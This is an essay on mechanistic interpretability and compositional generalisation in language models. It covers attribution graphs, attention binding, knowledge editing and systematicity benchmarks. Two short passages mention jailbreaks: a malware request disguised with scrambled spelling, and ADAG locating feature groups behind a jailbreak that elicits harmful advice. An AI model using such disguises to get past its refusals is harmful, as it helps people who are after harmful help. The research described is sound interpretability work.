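Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs informative for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their published examples a biased sample, and even in those they explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

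Error terms are part of the problem. The best transcoder for Haiku had an average reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model. An error term can influence later features, but the graph doesn't explain where it came from. Errors also accumulate along a path. In one example graph from the smaller model, features and tokens supplied 80 per cent of the weighted input to the important features, but only 61 per cent of the influence on the answer came from the prompt along paths without error terms. If every step lost a fifth, two steps would leave 64 per cent. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and random capitals, nearly all the nodes on those words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered Haiku's refusal.

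Holding attention fixed leaves a more serious gap in explanation by parts. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally", but not to the fact that "Aunt" came before it. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph attributes the answer "B" to the letter B in the list, but doesn't show how the model matched the letter to 1945. Both answers depend on which items go together, "Aunt" with "Sally" and "B" with 1945, and a transformer uses attention to match them.

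A transcoder can also reproduce a model's activations through a different computation from the model's own. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer had "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features that reinforced one another over several layers. A cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with a few early features. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it is wrong if the original model contains the chain. Georg Lange and colleagues argued in 2026 that training encourages cross-layer transcoders to learn unfaithful circuits. One reason to expect this is that a single feature that writes to many layers can incur a smaller sparsity penalty than a chain of features.

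Ameisen and colleagues measured how well the graphs predict the effects of changes. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of removing the first. The predicted and actual effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer after a change, but the discrepancies grew over further layers. The graphs are therefore fairly reliable for direct effects but much less reliable for long chains of effects.

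Individual features are often too narrow. When Haiku completed 12 prompts with the word "during", no single feature was active for all 12. A researcher can group the relevant features under the name "say 'during'", but sharing a name doesn't show that they have a common cause.

### Extending the graphs

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing attention patterns four months after the original papers. An attention head compares a query from one token with a key from another. If the first token's vector is a sum of features pᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and the second's is a sum of features sⱼ with strengths bⱼ, the score, apart from constants, is

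score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (pᵢᵀ M sⱼ),

where M is a fixed matrix for that head. Each term belongs to a pair of features, so a researcher can ask which pairs made the model attend to "Sally". With 235 active features on each side, there are about 55,000 pairs for every two tokens.

The products aᵢbⱼ are the entries of a tensor product. Attention thus performs the kind of multiplication Smolensky needed for binding, although it produces a single number instead of a new vector. This multiplication makes attention a natural place to look for operations that depend on arrangement. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* also divides attention scores among interpretable features, and measures how much of each score the features leave unexplained.

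Labelling by hand has been another weak point. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates it. The system groups features by what affects them and what they affect, has a language model describe each group, and scores the descriptions. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it found groups that were responsible for a jailbreak eliciting harmful advice and that researchers could use to steer the model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses edits to facts to locate knowledge in attribution graphs.

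Several organisations have reproduced the basic method. A joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, reports that the graphs generally make sense, though some components are uninterpretable and some pieces are missing. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* also supports the method, but suggests that sparse replacement models may divide a mechanism differently from the original model.

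### Is there a rule for addition?

The joint review calls attribution graphs "execution traces". A graph shows how a model computes 36 + 59, but not how it adds numbers in general. Researchers might find the general rule by comparing many graphs, if a compact one exists.

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models don't use an algorithm for arithmetic. They located the components that the models use for arithmetic and examined individual neurons. Many of these responded to a simple pattern, such as an operand or a result within a certain range, and raised the probability of the answers that fitted it. No neuron computed the sum, but an unordered combination of these heuristics, which they called a "bag of heuristics", accounted for most of the models' accuracy.

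In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) found that the models they studied represent numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles for remainders. On a circle with ten positions, each unit is 36 degrees, so 6 lies at 216 degrees and 9 at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, the same position as 180, which represents 5, the last digit of 15. This method is closer to a rule because adding angles gives the last digit of any sum without a separate entry for each pair.

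These two accounts may describe the same computation. A transcoder is likely to divide a circle into many narrow features, as sparse autoencoders tend to do with the days of the week. The joint review says that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure in this way. So a table of digit pairs in an attribution graph is weak evidence that the model has no trigonometric rule. But Ameisen and colleagues found some important features that repeating waves don't describe, such as one for sums that begin with 95. They think their features and the helix show much the same method at different levels of precision.

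Even the heuristics are more compact than a list of answers. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, but only 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of last digits. Ameisen and colleagues examined the weights between features active on these 10,000 problems and found a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59. A small table of last digits, combined with a rough estimate of the sum's size, can therefore explain many answers, even if it isn't the method taught in schools.

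### One picture, two kinds of network

A correct answer doesn't reveal how a network is organised. Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* with small networks that draw pictures by taking the coordinates of each point and outputting its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved images by repeatedly choosing the variants they liked. The researchers used ordinary training to make other networks produce almost the same images.

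In a Picbreeder network that drew a skull, single weights controlled meaningful changes, such as opening the mouth, but changing one weight in the conventionally trained network tended to distort the picture in ways that made no sense. Kumar and colleagues call its representation fractured, because it handles one regularity in several unconnected places, and entangled, because things that should vary separately affect one another.

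The finding undermines any inference from good behaviour to compositional structure, but it is weaker evidence about language models. Each of these networks had to learn only one image, so training did not favour representing a mouth in a way that would work for other faces. Li and Webb's transformers developed general roles only when their training data were varied enough. Haiku's features are also evidence against complete fragmentation, since many in its middle layers responded to the same content in English, French and Chinese, and this overlap was greater than in a smaller model. Yet the 12 prompts for "during" had no feature in common, so a large model may contain both shared and fragmented representations.

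### Many beliefs in one set of weights

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon raised a related problem in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). We ordinarily explain what people do by citing particular beliefs. Suppose a butler says he spent the night at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau believes the hotel is closed and also that the train no longer runs. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, but we assume it makes sense to ask which one did. For that to make sense, each belief must be a separate state that can have effects without the other.

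Their example of a system without such states was a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it on 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur" and "fish have fins", to give an output near 1 for true and near 0 for false. It also judged new propositions sensibly. They then trained a second network on the same propositions plus "fish have eggs". Both networks judged the original 16 correctly, but their weights differed throughout. No weight encoded just one proposition, and the researchers could find nothing shared by the two networks that corresponded to the belief that dogs have fur. They drew the eliminativist conclusion that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs as we ordinarily understand them.

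The step from shared weights to no separate states is too quick. Take a single unit with weights (1, 2), where a positive total means "true". Code "dogs have fur" as (1, 1) and "fish have fur" as (1, −1). The totals are 3 and −1, so both judgements are right, and each depends on both weights. But the weights can be divided into two components:

(1, 2) = (1.5, 1.5) + (−0.5, 0.5).

The first component produces all of the unit's output for dogs and contributes 0 to its output for fish, while the second does the reverse. Adding (−3, −3) to the weights makes the unit's output "no" for whether dogs have fur, without changing its output for fish.

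Suppose we add a third proposition, "cats have fur", coded as (1, 0). The original weights correctly give it a total of 1. After the edit, the weights are (−2, −1) and the total is −2, so the unit now classifies "cats have fur" as false too. Adding (0, −6) to the original weights instead keeps the total for cats at 1 and still brings the total for dogs to −3, but it raises the total for fish to 5, so the unit classifies "fish have fur" as true. With two weights and three propositions, it is impossible to change one total by an arbitrary amount and leave the other two unchanged. Whether a belief has a separable state therefore depends on how much the codes overlap and how many dimensions there are.

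Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) used a similar principle to edit language models in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They treat a matrix W in an MLP as a memory that turns a vector k for a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, into a vector with information about it. To store the new information v, they change the matrix to

W + (v − Wk)uᵀ,

where u · k = 1. This makes the output for k exactly v. They choose u to disturb the outputs for other subjects as little as possible on average, which is an approximate version of the dual vectors used for unbinding.

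The success of such edits counts against the view that distributed storage makes it impossible to change one fact alone. But Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the layers where tracing seemed to locate a fact were not a good guide to where an edit would work best. So an edit can succeed without revealing where the model originally stored the fact, just as an intervention can succeed by acting through a false variable.

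The edits also often lack effects that a change of belief would usually have. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing one fact also changes related ones. For example, if a model is edited to say that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, it should also say that he is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. The editing methods they tested often failed to produce such changes consistently. This partly supports Ramsey, Stich and Garon, because someone who acquired the belief would usually draw the obvious conclusion. But people also fail to draw conclusions from their beliefs, so these failures don't prove that the model has no belief to change.

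A more direct test is to look for components of the weights like the two in the example. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun et al., 2025) proposed a method for finding them. The components must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be necessary for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. On small artificial networks, the method recovered known mechanisms, including some that superposition had spread over the same weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq et al., 2025) made the approach more practical by using simpler components. These results show that mechanisms can be separable even when individual weights are not, but they don't show that each fact in a language model has its own component. Even the 1990 network might have divided into components for shared properties, such as what dogs and cats have in common, instead of one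 for each proposition.

Attribution graphs also bear on the question about Clouseau, because they show which information a model used on one occasion. In the Dallas example, the route through "Texas" was active and changing it altered the answer, while other things Haiku had learned about Texas played no evident part. Ramsey, Stich and Garon would reply that beliefs persist after the network has processed its input, but activations don't. A lasting belief would need a stable part of the weights that produces the "Texas" features whenever they are relevant, and a single graph can't establish that such a part exists.

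### What kind of theory do these networks need?

In *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, Boleda (2025) argues that language models contain both symbolic and distributed processing because language requires both. Subject-verb agreement mostly follows rules, but no rule determines when to say "fast" and when to say "swift". A network can accommodate both because its units are nonlinear, which lets the same unit respond in a graded or a nearly all-or-nothing way. For example, the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises from 0.38 to 0.62 as x goes from −0.5 to 0.5, but only from 0.993 to 0.998 as x goes from 5 to 6.

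Boleda calls a mechanism near-symbolic if a small part of the network has a causal role in representing or processing a single linguistic category. In one translation model, changing a single neuron changed the translation of "the interested parties" from the feminine "las partes interesadas" to the masculine "los partidos interesados", where "partidos" means political parties. Another of her examples is a circuit in GPT-2-small that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the other.

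The second example is much better evidence of a symbolic operation because the circuit responds to whether a name is repeated, which is a fact about the form of the text. The gender neuron is only a local code, and Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a local code can be as unstructured as any other. Boleda's definition concerns how small a mechanism is, while Fodor and Pylyshyn's concerns parts and how they are arranged, so a fully distributed network could meet their definition but not hers. Boleda acknowledges that her definition is fuzzy, and she doesn't think researchers can reduce language models to symbolic systems.

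Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) reject the symbolic half of this synthesis in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*. They distinguish rules, which are compact and extend beyond experience, from conventions, which are complex regularities that a learner absorbs from experience. English speakers say "he drove her crazy" or "he drove her bananas" but not "he drove her sad", and a language model can learn this pattern without a general rule. In their view, models treat agreement and past tenses in fundamentally the same way. They also point out that attention heads that seem to identify direct objects are sensitive to whether the object is plausible, which a purely grammatical operation wouldn't be.

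Nastase and colleagues answer the suggestion that a language model implements a symbol system by comparing the two at three levels. Their goals differ because a model learns to predict text instead of working out a grammar, and their procedures differ because a model transforms continuous vectors. Their physical realisations also differ. Although both kinds of system can run on different hardware to some degree, language models resemble biological neural networks much more closely than rule-based systems do. The researchers conclude that explaining language will require a new kind of theory.

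They are right to warn that a decodable category may have no effect on the model, and the warning often applies to probing studies. But the argument from procedures doesn't work as it stands. Tensor products are continuous vectors too, yet operations on them can have exact symbolic counterparts. The edits to GPT-OSS show that descriptions in terms of words and roles can also predict what a trained model does, at least on simple tasks. The argument from goals has a similar gap, because a network trained to predict text might learn a grammar to do so. Their case is strongest for patterns like "drive her crazy", for which nobody has found a short rule that gives the same results.

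Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott object to the search for mechanisms as a whole. Their 2025 article *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that such systems rarely have a short explanation in terms of their smallest parts. They add that years of work on interpretability have produced few practical results. They prefer to work top-down, starting with patterns across a whole network that correspond to concepts such as honesty and studying how these patterns affect behaviour.

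Interpretability researchers accept much of the premise. Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent finding was the complexity behind even simple responses. They also say that failing to find a problem with their present methods would be only slight evidence that a model was safe. But they expect the mechanisms of more capable models to be increasingly hard to guess in advance, so researchers need a way to explore a model without a hypothesis. A trained user can often see the main mechanisms in a successful graph within ten minutes and usually understand the overall picture in an hour or two.

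Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath draw the opposite lesson from biology, where researchers study molecules, cells and ecosystems with different models and no one level replaces the others. A top-down direction for honesty and a bottom-up circuit for addition could be equally useful for different questions. A direction for honesty is itself a part of a distributed representation, so the disagreement with Hendrycks and Hiscott is more about how large the useful parts are than about whether networks have meaningful parts. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath also credit experiments on behaviour alone with many of the most important discoveries about language models, including their ability to learn a new task from examples in the prompt.

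## Do networks handle new combinations?

Behavioural tests of systematicity check whether a network can handle familiar words or operations in combinations that were absent from its training. Small networks failed such tests badly around 2018 to 2020, while the strongest models of 2026 solve most puzzles designed to be unfamiliar. These results don't settle whether the networks' representations have parts, because a network can answer correctly without structured representations or fail despite having them.

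### Behaviour and representation

*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) separates two properties that researchers often treat as one. A network is behaviourally systematic if it handles new combinations correctly. It is representationally systematic if its internal states consist of parts that it reuses in other states. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about representations, but most of the benchmarks presented as responses to it test only behaviour.

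Psychologists face this problem when they study animals. In one common task, an animal sees two matching red shapes and has to choose a pair of matching blue shapes over a mismatched pair. Psychologists once took success as evidence that the animal understood "same" and "different", until experiments showed that some animals were responding only to how varied the shapes were. Failure is also ambiguous, since a young child may know that a hidden toy still exists but be too distracted to look for it.

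Vegner and colleagues apply both lessons to networks. If a shortcut can solve a task, we can't learn much about a network's representations from whether it succeeds. If the task requires systematicity and the network succeeds, Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer that it has structured representations, but researchers would still have to look inside the network to find them. Finding none would be a major result because it would fully answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. If the network fails, it may lack structured representations or have them but not use them.

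### What the standard benchmarks test

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni's SCAN (2018) is a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. A network must translate each command into actions, so "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes "turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk". In the hardest version, the network sees one word, such as "run", only by itself during training, and then must translate "run twice and jump". Recurrent networks failed this test even though they had learned the training commands almost perfectly.

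COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, uses English sentences. The network has to write out who did what to whom in a logical notation, shown here in simplified form:

| | Sentence | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A hedgehog ate the cake | hedgehog(1), cake(4), eat-agent(2, 1), eat-theme(2, 4) |
| Test | The baby liked the hedgehog | baby(1), hedgehog(4), like-agent(2, 1), like-theme(2, 4) |

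The numbers are word positions, counting from 0. If "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject in training, the test sentence puts it in a new role. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) reports that in the original results, transformers scored 96 to 99 per cent on sentences like those in training and 16 to 35 per cent on the new combinations.

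Not all tests of this kind are equally demanding. Vegner and colleagues graded them on Hadley's scale, in which only strong systematicity requires words in positions they never had in training:

| Test | Grade it requires |
|---|---|
| SCAN, commands withheld at random | Probably weak |
| SCAN, longer action sequences than in training | At least quasi-systematic |
| SCAN, a word seen only by itself | Strong, but without nested clauses |
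| PCFG SET (operations on strings), new pairs of operations | Probably weak |
| PCFG SET, longer series of operations | At least quasi-systematic |
| COGS | Strong |
| Pictures that recombine properties such as colour and shape | Weak |

The random version of SCAN is easy because its longer commands contain the shorter ones. Even with 98 per cent of the commands withheld, a simple command in the test set appeared in the training set about eight times on average.

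COGS tests the right grade of systematicity but has another flaw, its notation. In 2023, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues rewrote the logical formulas without changing their meaning, removing irrelevant symbols and weakening the accidental link between a word's grammatical position and its number. The same kinds of model then did much better on new sentence structures, so the notation caused at least part of the original failure.

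The early scores are also out of date. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) describes methods that reach perfect or near-perfect accuracy on SCAN and COGS, though they need extra training examples or special architectures that may not work at larger scale.

### Learning many small languages

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on 100,000 short episodes, each with its own miniature grammar of made-up words and coloured circles. In one episode, the network might see that "dax" means red, "wif" means green and "dax fep" means red red, and then have to interpret "wif fep". The correct answer is green green. Because the words change meaning between episodes, the network can't memorise them and has to work out each grammar from the examples. Lake and Baroni reported that it generalised about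 as systematically as people do, and presented this as evidence against Fodor and Pylyshyn.

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) retested the released network. Lake and Baroni had said that their test episodes required only new combinations of rules from training, not new rules. Woydt and colleagues found that most of the combinations weren't new either. When they ignored which word stood for which colour or operation, 179 of the 200 test episodes had a set of operations that also occurred in training.

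They then ran every question ten times. In the three worst episodes, the network was right 41, 52 and 54 per cent of the time. In the worst one, "fep" meant "twice" and "gazzer" meant "thrice", but the network often treated "fep" as "thrice" too. The only example containing "fep" was a colour word followed by "gazzer fep", and its answer was six circles. If "fep" had meant "thrice", the answer would have been nine circles, which is more than the network can produce.

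In another episode, the network grouped the words differently depending on which colours the question mentioned, even though the question's structure was the same. This failure is more serious for a claim about structure than misreading "twice" as "thrice", because an operation that depends on form should ignore the colours. The misreading could be a single mistake that the network applies consistently.

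The results show that the network is not reliably systematic, but they don't rule out that this kind of training helps. The three episodes were chosen as the worst of 200, so they provide little evidence about average performance. Familiarity with the set of operations is also not enough to produce the answers, because the network must still infer which word names which operation.

Woydt and colleagues attribute some of the errors to the network having to answer immediately, with no chance to check a rule against the examples. Recent language models that reason in text before answering don't have that limit. Russin and colleagues suggest that ordinary training on large amounts of text is itself a kind of meta-learning, so language models may acquire the same skill without anyone designing the training episodes.

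### The strongest models of 2026

ARC-AGI is a series of tests built from puzzles that a system should not have seen before. In the latest version, ARC-AGI-3, the system enters small game-like environments without being told the rules or the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, which runs the tests, gives the model's score as 62.7 per cent in the standard setup, where it can keep notes as it plays. The model scored 99.9 per cent in a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels.

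Progress on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles has been just as fast. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score on the private puzzles rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026. The failures on SCAN and COGS are no longer evidence that neural networks in general can't handle new combinations.

These scores are harder to place on Hadley's scale. Vegner and colleagues note that nobody has systematically described how the original ARC puzzles combine their concepts, so no one can say objectively which grade they test. But ARC Prize's report does say that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the mechanics of each new environment as logical rules, in its own compact shorthand, when it solved them.

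Gary Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the result vindicating, but adds that outsiders don't know how robust the ability is or how the system works. The notes are plainly a classical representation, because the symbols are there in the text. They explain some of the behaviour without any analysis of vectors, but they don't explain how the network turns what it observes into rules, or how it applies a rule once it has read it.

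Models can also get help from a conventional program. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) cite studies from 2022 to 2026 and say that models that solve superhuman tasks are still unreliable at combining familiar skills. They trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. The model alone often did better than the assisted versions on the short tasks but improved less on the long ones. The version that generalised best wrote code to cut a long text into pieces, called a language model on each piece, and combined the results, so each call resembled something the model could already do.

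In that system, the program arranges the parts and the network performs operations on them. Fodor and Pylyshyn could fairly claim it as a classical architecture with neural components. Its success is evidence that structure helps with unfamiliar tasks, but not that the network itself contains that structure.

### Can a test combination still be new?

With SCAN and COGS, researchers controlled all of a network's training data, but they can't do this for a model trained on much of the internet. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, call the problem combination leakage. Even if none of the test combinations appear in the examples given to a model, they may have appeared in its original training data. Vegner and colleagues conclude that researchers may have to limit claims of strong systematicity to models they train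 themselves.

One way to rule out memorised answers is to keep test puzzles private, as ARC's organisers do with some of theirs. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, so people can solve them without special training. But even a private puzzle can combine ideas in a way that is common elsewhere.

Researchers can also invent the test material. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes tests that use familiar words but made-up rules of grammar, such as one that requires a second, unrelated verb in every sentence. Every model tested, including GPT-4o, showed some ability to follow all the rules except the hardest.

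Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by showing a model all 16 four-letter strings in a small code, with the 4 × 4 grid that each one produces, and asking for a program that generates the grids. Each position in the string has two possible letters, and each letter determines four cells. A program that captures this needs eight entries, each linking one letter to four cells, for a total size of 8 × (1 + 4) = 40. A program that lists the examples needs 16 entries, each linking four letters to 16 cells, for a total size of 16 × (4 + 16) = 320.

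OpenAI's o3-mini wrote programs with an average size of 47 when each letter controlled one row, and 318 when each letter controlled four scattered cells. The larger programs still made almost no mistakes, but they were very close to lists. A test of the grids alone would have given both kinds of program nearly full marks. The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, so its scores don't describe the best current models, but the method would work for them too.

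Even a combination that is certainly absent from the training data may not be new in the way that matters. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply a series of operations to six-letter strings. Among the operations were "filter", which keeps only the vowels, "mode", which returns the most frequent letter, and "sort". Here are two series applied to two strings:

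| String | Filter, then mode, then sort | Mode, then sort, then filter |
|---|---|---|
| eaetbe | e | e |
| tatbet | a | nothing |

The two series give the same result whenever the most frequent letter is a vowel, so a network that learned one of them in training can correctly answer many questions about the other without combining anything.

Pruthi and colleagues measured how much of the test set had such a partner in the training set. For transformers that learned only the final answers, this overlap strongly predicted accuracy, which fell to nearly zero when there was no overlap. Two series counted as partners even if they agreed on only 1 per cent of strings, so this was a strict test. Partners also matter for larger models. When the researchers added equivalent programs to Llama 3 8B's fine-tuning data, the model scored significantly higher on predicting the output of code.

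They recommend calling a combination new only if it computes a function that no training combination computes. By that standard, some of the successes in earlier studies of networks that answer directly may have come from overlap between the training and test functions. The result applies less clearly to models that write out intermediate steps. Pruthi and colleagues trained some transformers to do this, and those models performed worse mainly when operations appeared in unfamiliar positions or next to unfamiliar neighbours.

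### Compositional codes without compositional behaviour

Researchers using tensor-product equations found compositional codes in nearly every network they examined, including ordinary recurrent networks and transformers. Yet networks of the same general kinds did badly on COGS. McCoy and colleagues discuss this puzzle, but their test with withheld pairs doesn't resolve it, because they withheld the pairs when fitting the equation, not when training the network.

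They suggest that a network may develop compositional codes only for the combinations it has met. Their illustration is word2vec, an early method that learns one vector for each word and stores the vectors in a table. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training gives "man" the vector (1, 0), "woman" (0, 1), "king" (3, 2) and "queen" (2, 3). Then

king − man + woman = (3, 2) − (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (2, 3),

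which is "queen". This looks like a system that builds words from gender and royalty, but word2vec never does the sum. Training moved each entry into place separately, because words with related uses ended up with related vectors. If the training text had never mentioned queens, nothing would have put a vector for "queen" at (2, 3). A researcher could still predict where the vector ought to be, but the system couldn't.

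The example proves that a code can be compositional without helping the system that uses it handle anything new. The hedgehog may not be such a case, because a transformer looks up its word vectors in a table but computes its sentence vectors, and a computation that works for "cat" as an object might also work for "hedgehog". McCoy and colleagues do not settle the question. Li and Webb's small transformers do fit the suggestion. Those trained with each word always in the same role could complete familiar kinds of pattern but failed when the roles were reversed.

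The other possibility is that the code is adequate but the rest of the network doesn't use it. Vegner and colleagues describe an experiment by Seijin Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) in which a transformer had to infer a few hidden variables from examples. The researchers could decode the variables from its activations, but the transformer answered wrongly on new combinations of them. It succeeded when they added a second network that took the decoded variables as input.

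A similar mismatch appears in pretrained language models. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant isn't a small animal. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested 12 models on questions like these. Linear classifiers could recover the right answers from the models' activations better than chance, and about equally well in all the models. But the models' own answers varied widely, and often got worse with size or with training to follow instructions.

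This evidence is weaker than it looks. On the test with cars and elephants, five of the 12 models scored exactly 33.33. With equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions, a model would get that score by giving the same answer every time, so some of the failures may have come from how the researchers posed the questions. The models were also fairly small and old, and the study relied on probes without interventions, as Dhar and colleagues acknowledge.

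An intervention could distinguish the two explanations for the hedgehog mistake. Researchers would fit a tensor-product equation to sentences with familiar combinations, use it to predict the vector for "The baby liked the hedgehog", and replace the network's own vector with the predicted one. If the network then gave the right answer, its mistake had been in building the vector. If it still got the sentence wrong, although the same replacement worked for familiar sentences, the mistake more likely came from the later stages.

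### Which codes carry over to new combinations?

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) assume that a system generalises to every combination and ask what its vectors must then look like. They study image models such as CLIP, which turns a picture into a vector. Simple linear classifiers can then read properties such as colour and shape from that vector.

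Take k properties with two values each. The classifiers learn from one starting combination plus the k combinations that differ from it in a single property. With ten properties, this means 11 of the 1,024 combinations. Uselis and colleagues require the classifiers to be right about all the others, and to give the same probabilities if they learn from a different set of this kind. They proved that, with standard training of the classifiers, the vectors must then have the form

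z = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_k,

where each u depends on one property only. Changing one property must also move the vector at right angles to the movement caused by changing any other.

An example with two properties, colour and shape, shows why. Suppose a red square is at (0, 0), a blue square at (1, 0) and a red circle at (0, 1). A classifier trained on these three to separate red from blue will put the boundary halfway between the two squares, where the first number is 0.5. If colour and shape add up, a blue circle is at (1, 1), and the classifier correctly labels it blue. If the blue circle is at (0.2, 1) instead, the classifier labels it red.

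A classifier trained on all four shapes could classify even this second arrangement correctly, for example by labelling a shape blue when its first number plus 0.4 times its second exceeds 0.5. So if a linear probe succeeds after training on every combination, that doesn't show that the code would support generalisation from only a few of them.

The researchers found the predicted structure, though only partially, in CLIP and two other families of image model, SigLIP and DINO. Models with more of this structure did better on unseen combinations, but this is a correlation. The theorem covers only linear classifiers reading a fixed vector and, as Uselis and colleagues note, leaves out binding. It therefore explains how a system could recognise both a person and a cat in an unusual picture, but not how it could tell which was sitting on which.

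Predicting behaviour from the shape of a representation has worked less well in other settings. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, notes that in some contexts no existing measure of representations has predicted what a model does. A measure may work for image models with linear classifiers but fail for a language model whose later layers do something more complicated.

### Explanations on unfamiliar inputs

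These findings limit how far researchers can extend an explanation by parts. Suppose an equation fits a model's vectors for thousands of ordinary sentences, and edits based on it nearly always work. The equation also predicts a vector for every untested sentence. If the model builds its vectors differently for unusual combinations, or its later stages handle them differently, the equation will predict sensible behaviour where the model goes wrong. Researchers most need an explanation for inputs they haven't thought of, because they can observe the model's behaviour on familiar ones directly.

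They can at least measure how quickly an explanation gets worse. Pruthi and colleagues describe how unfamiliar a test set is by comparing how often each operation occurs in each position in training and in the test. For one position and two operations, the measure is

D = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

where p is the first operation's share in the test and q its share in training. If p is 0.9, D is 0.37 when q is 0.5 and 1.76 when q is 0.1. Accuracy fell steadily as the average of this measure over all positions increased. Researchers could plot the errors of a tensor-product equation, or the failure rate of its edits, on the same scale. A limitivist should expect a curve that theory can predict, while an implementationalist should expect the parts to hold up even where performance suffers.

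Testing on new combinations requires knowing what was in the training data. Most developers of leading models don't publish that data, so it makes sense to start with small networks trained for the purpose and with models such as OLMo, whose training data is public. The test sentences would have to be new in function as well as in form. Otherwise an explanation, like a network, could pass by relying on combinations from the training data that function the same way.
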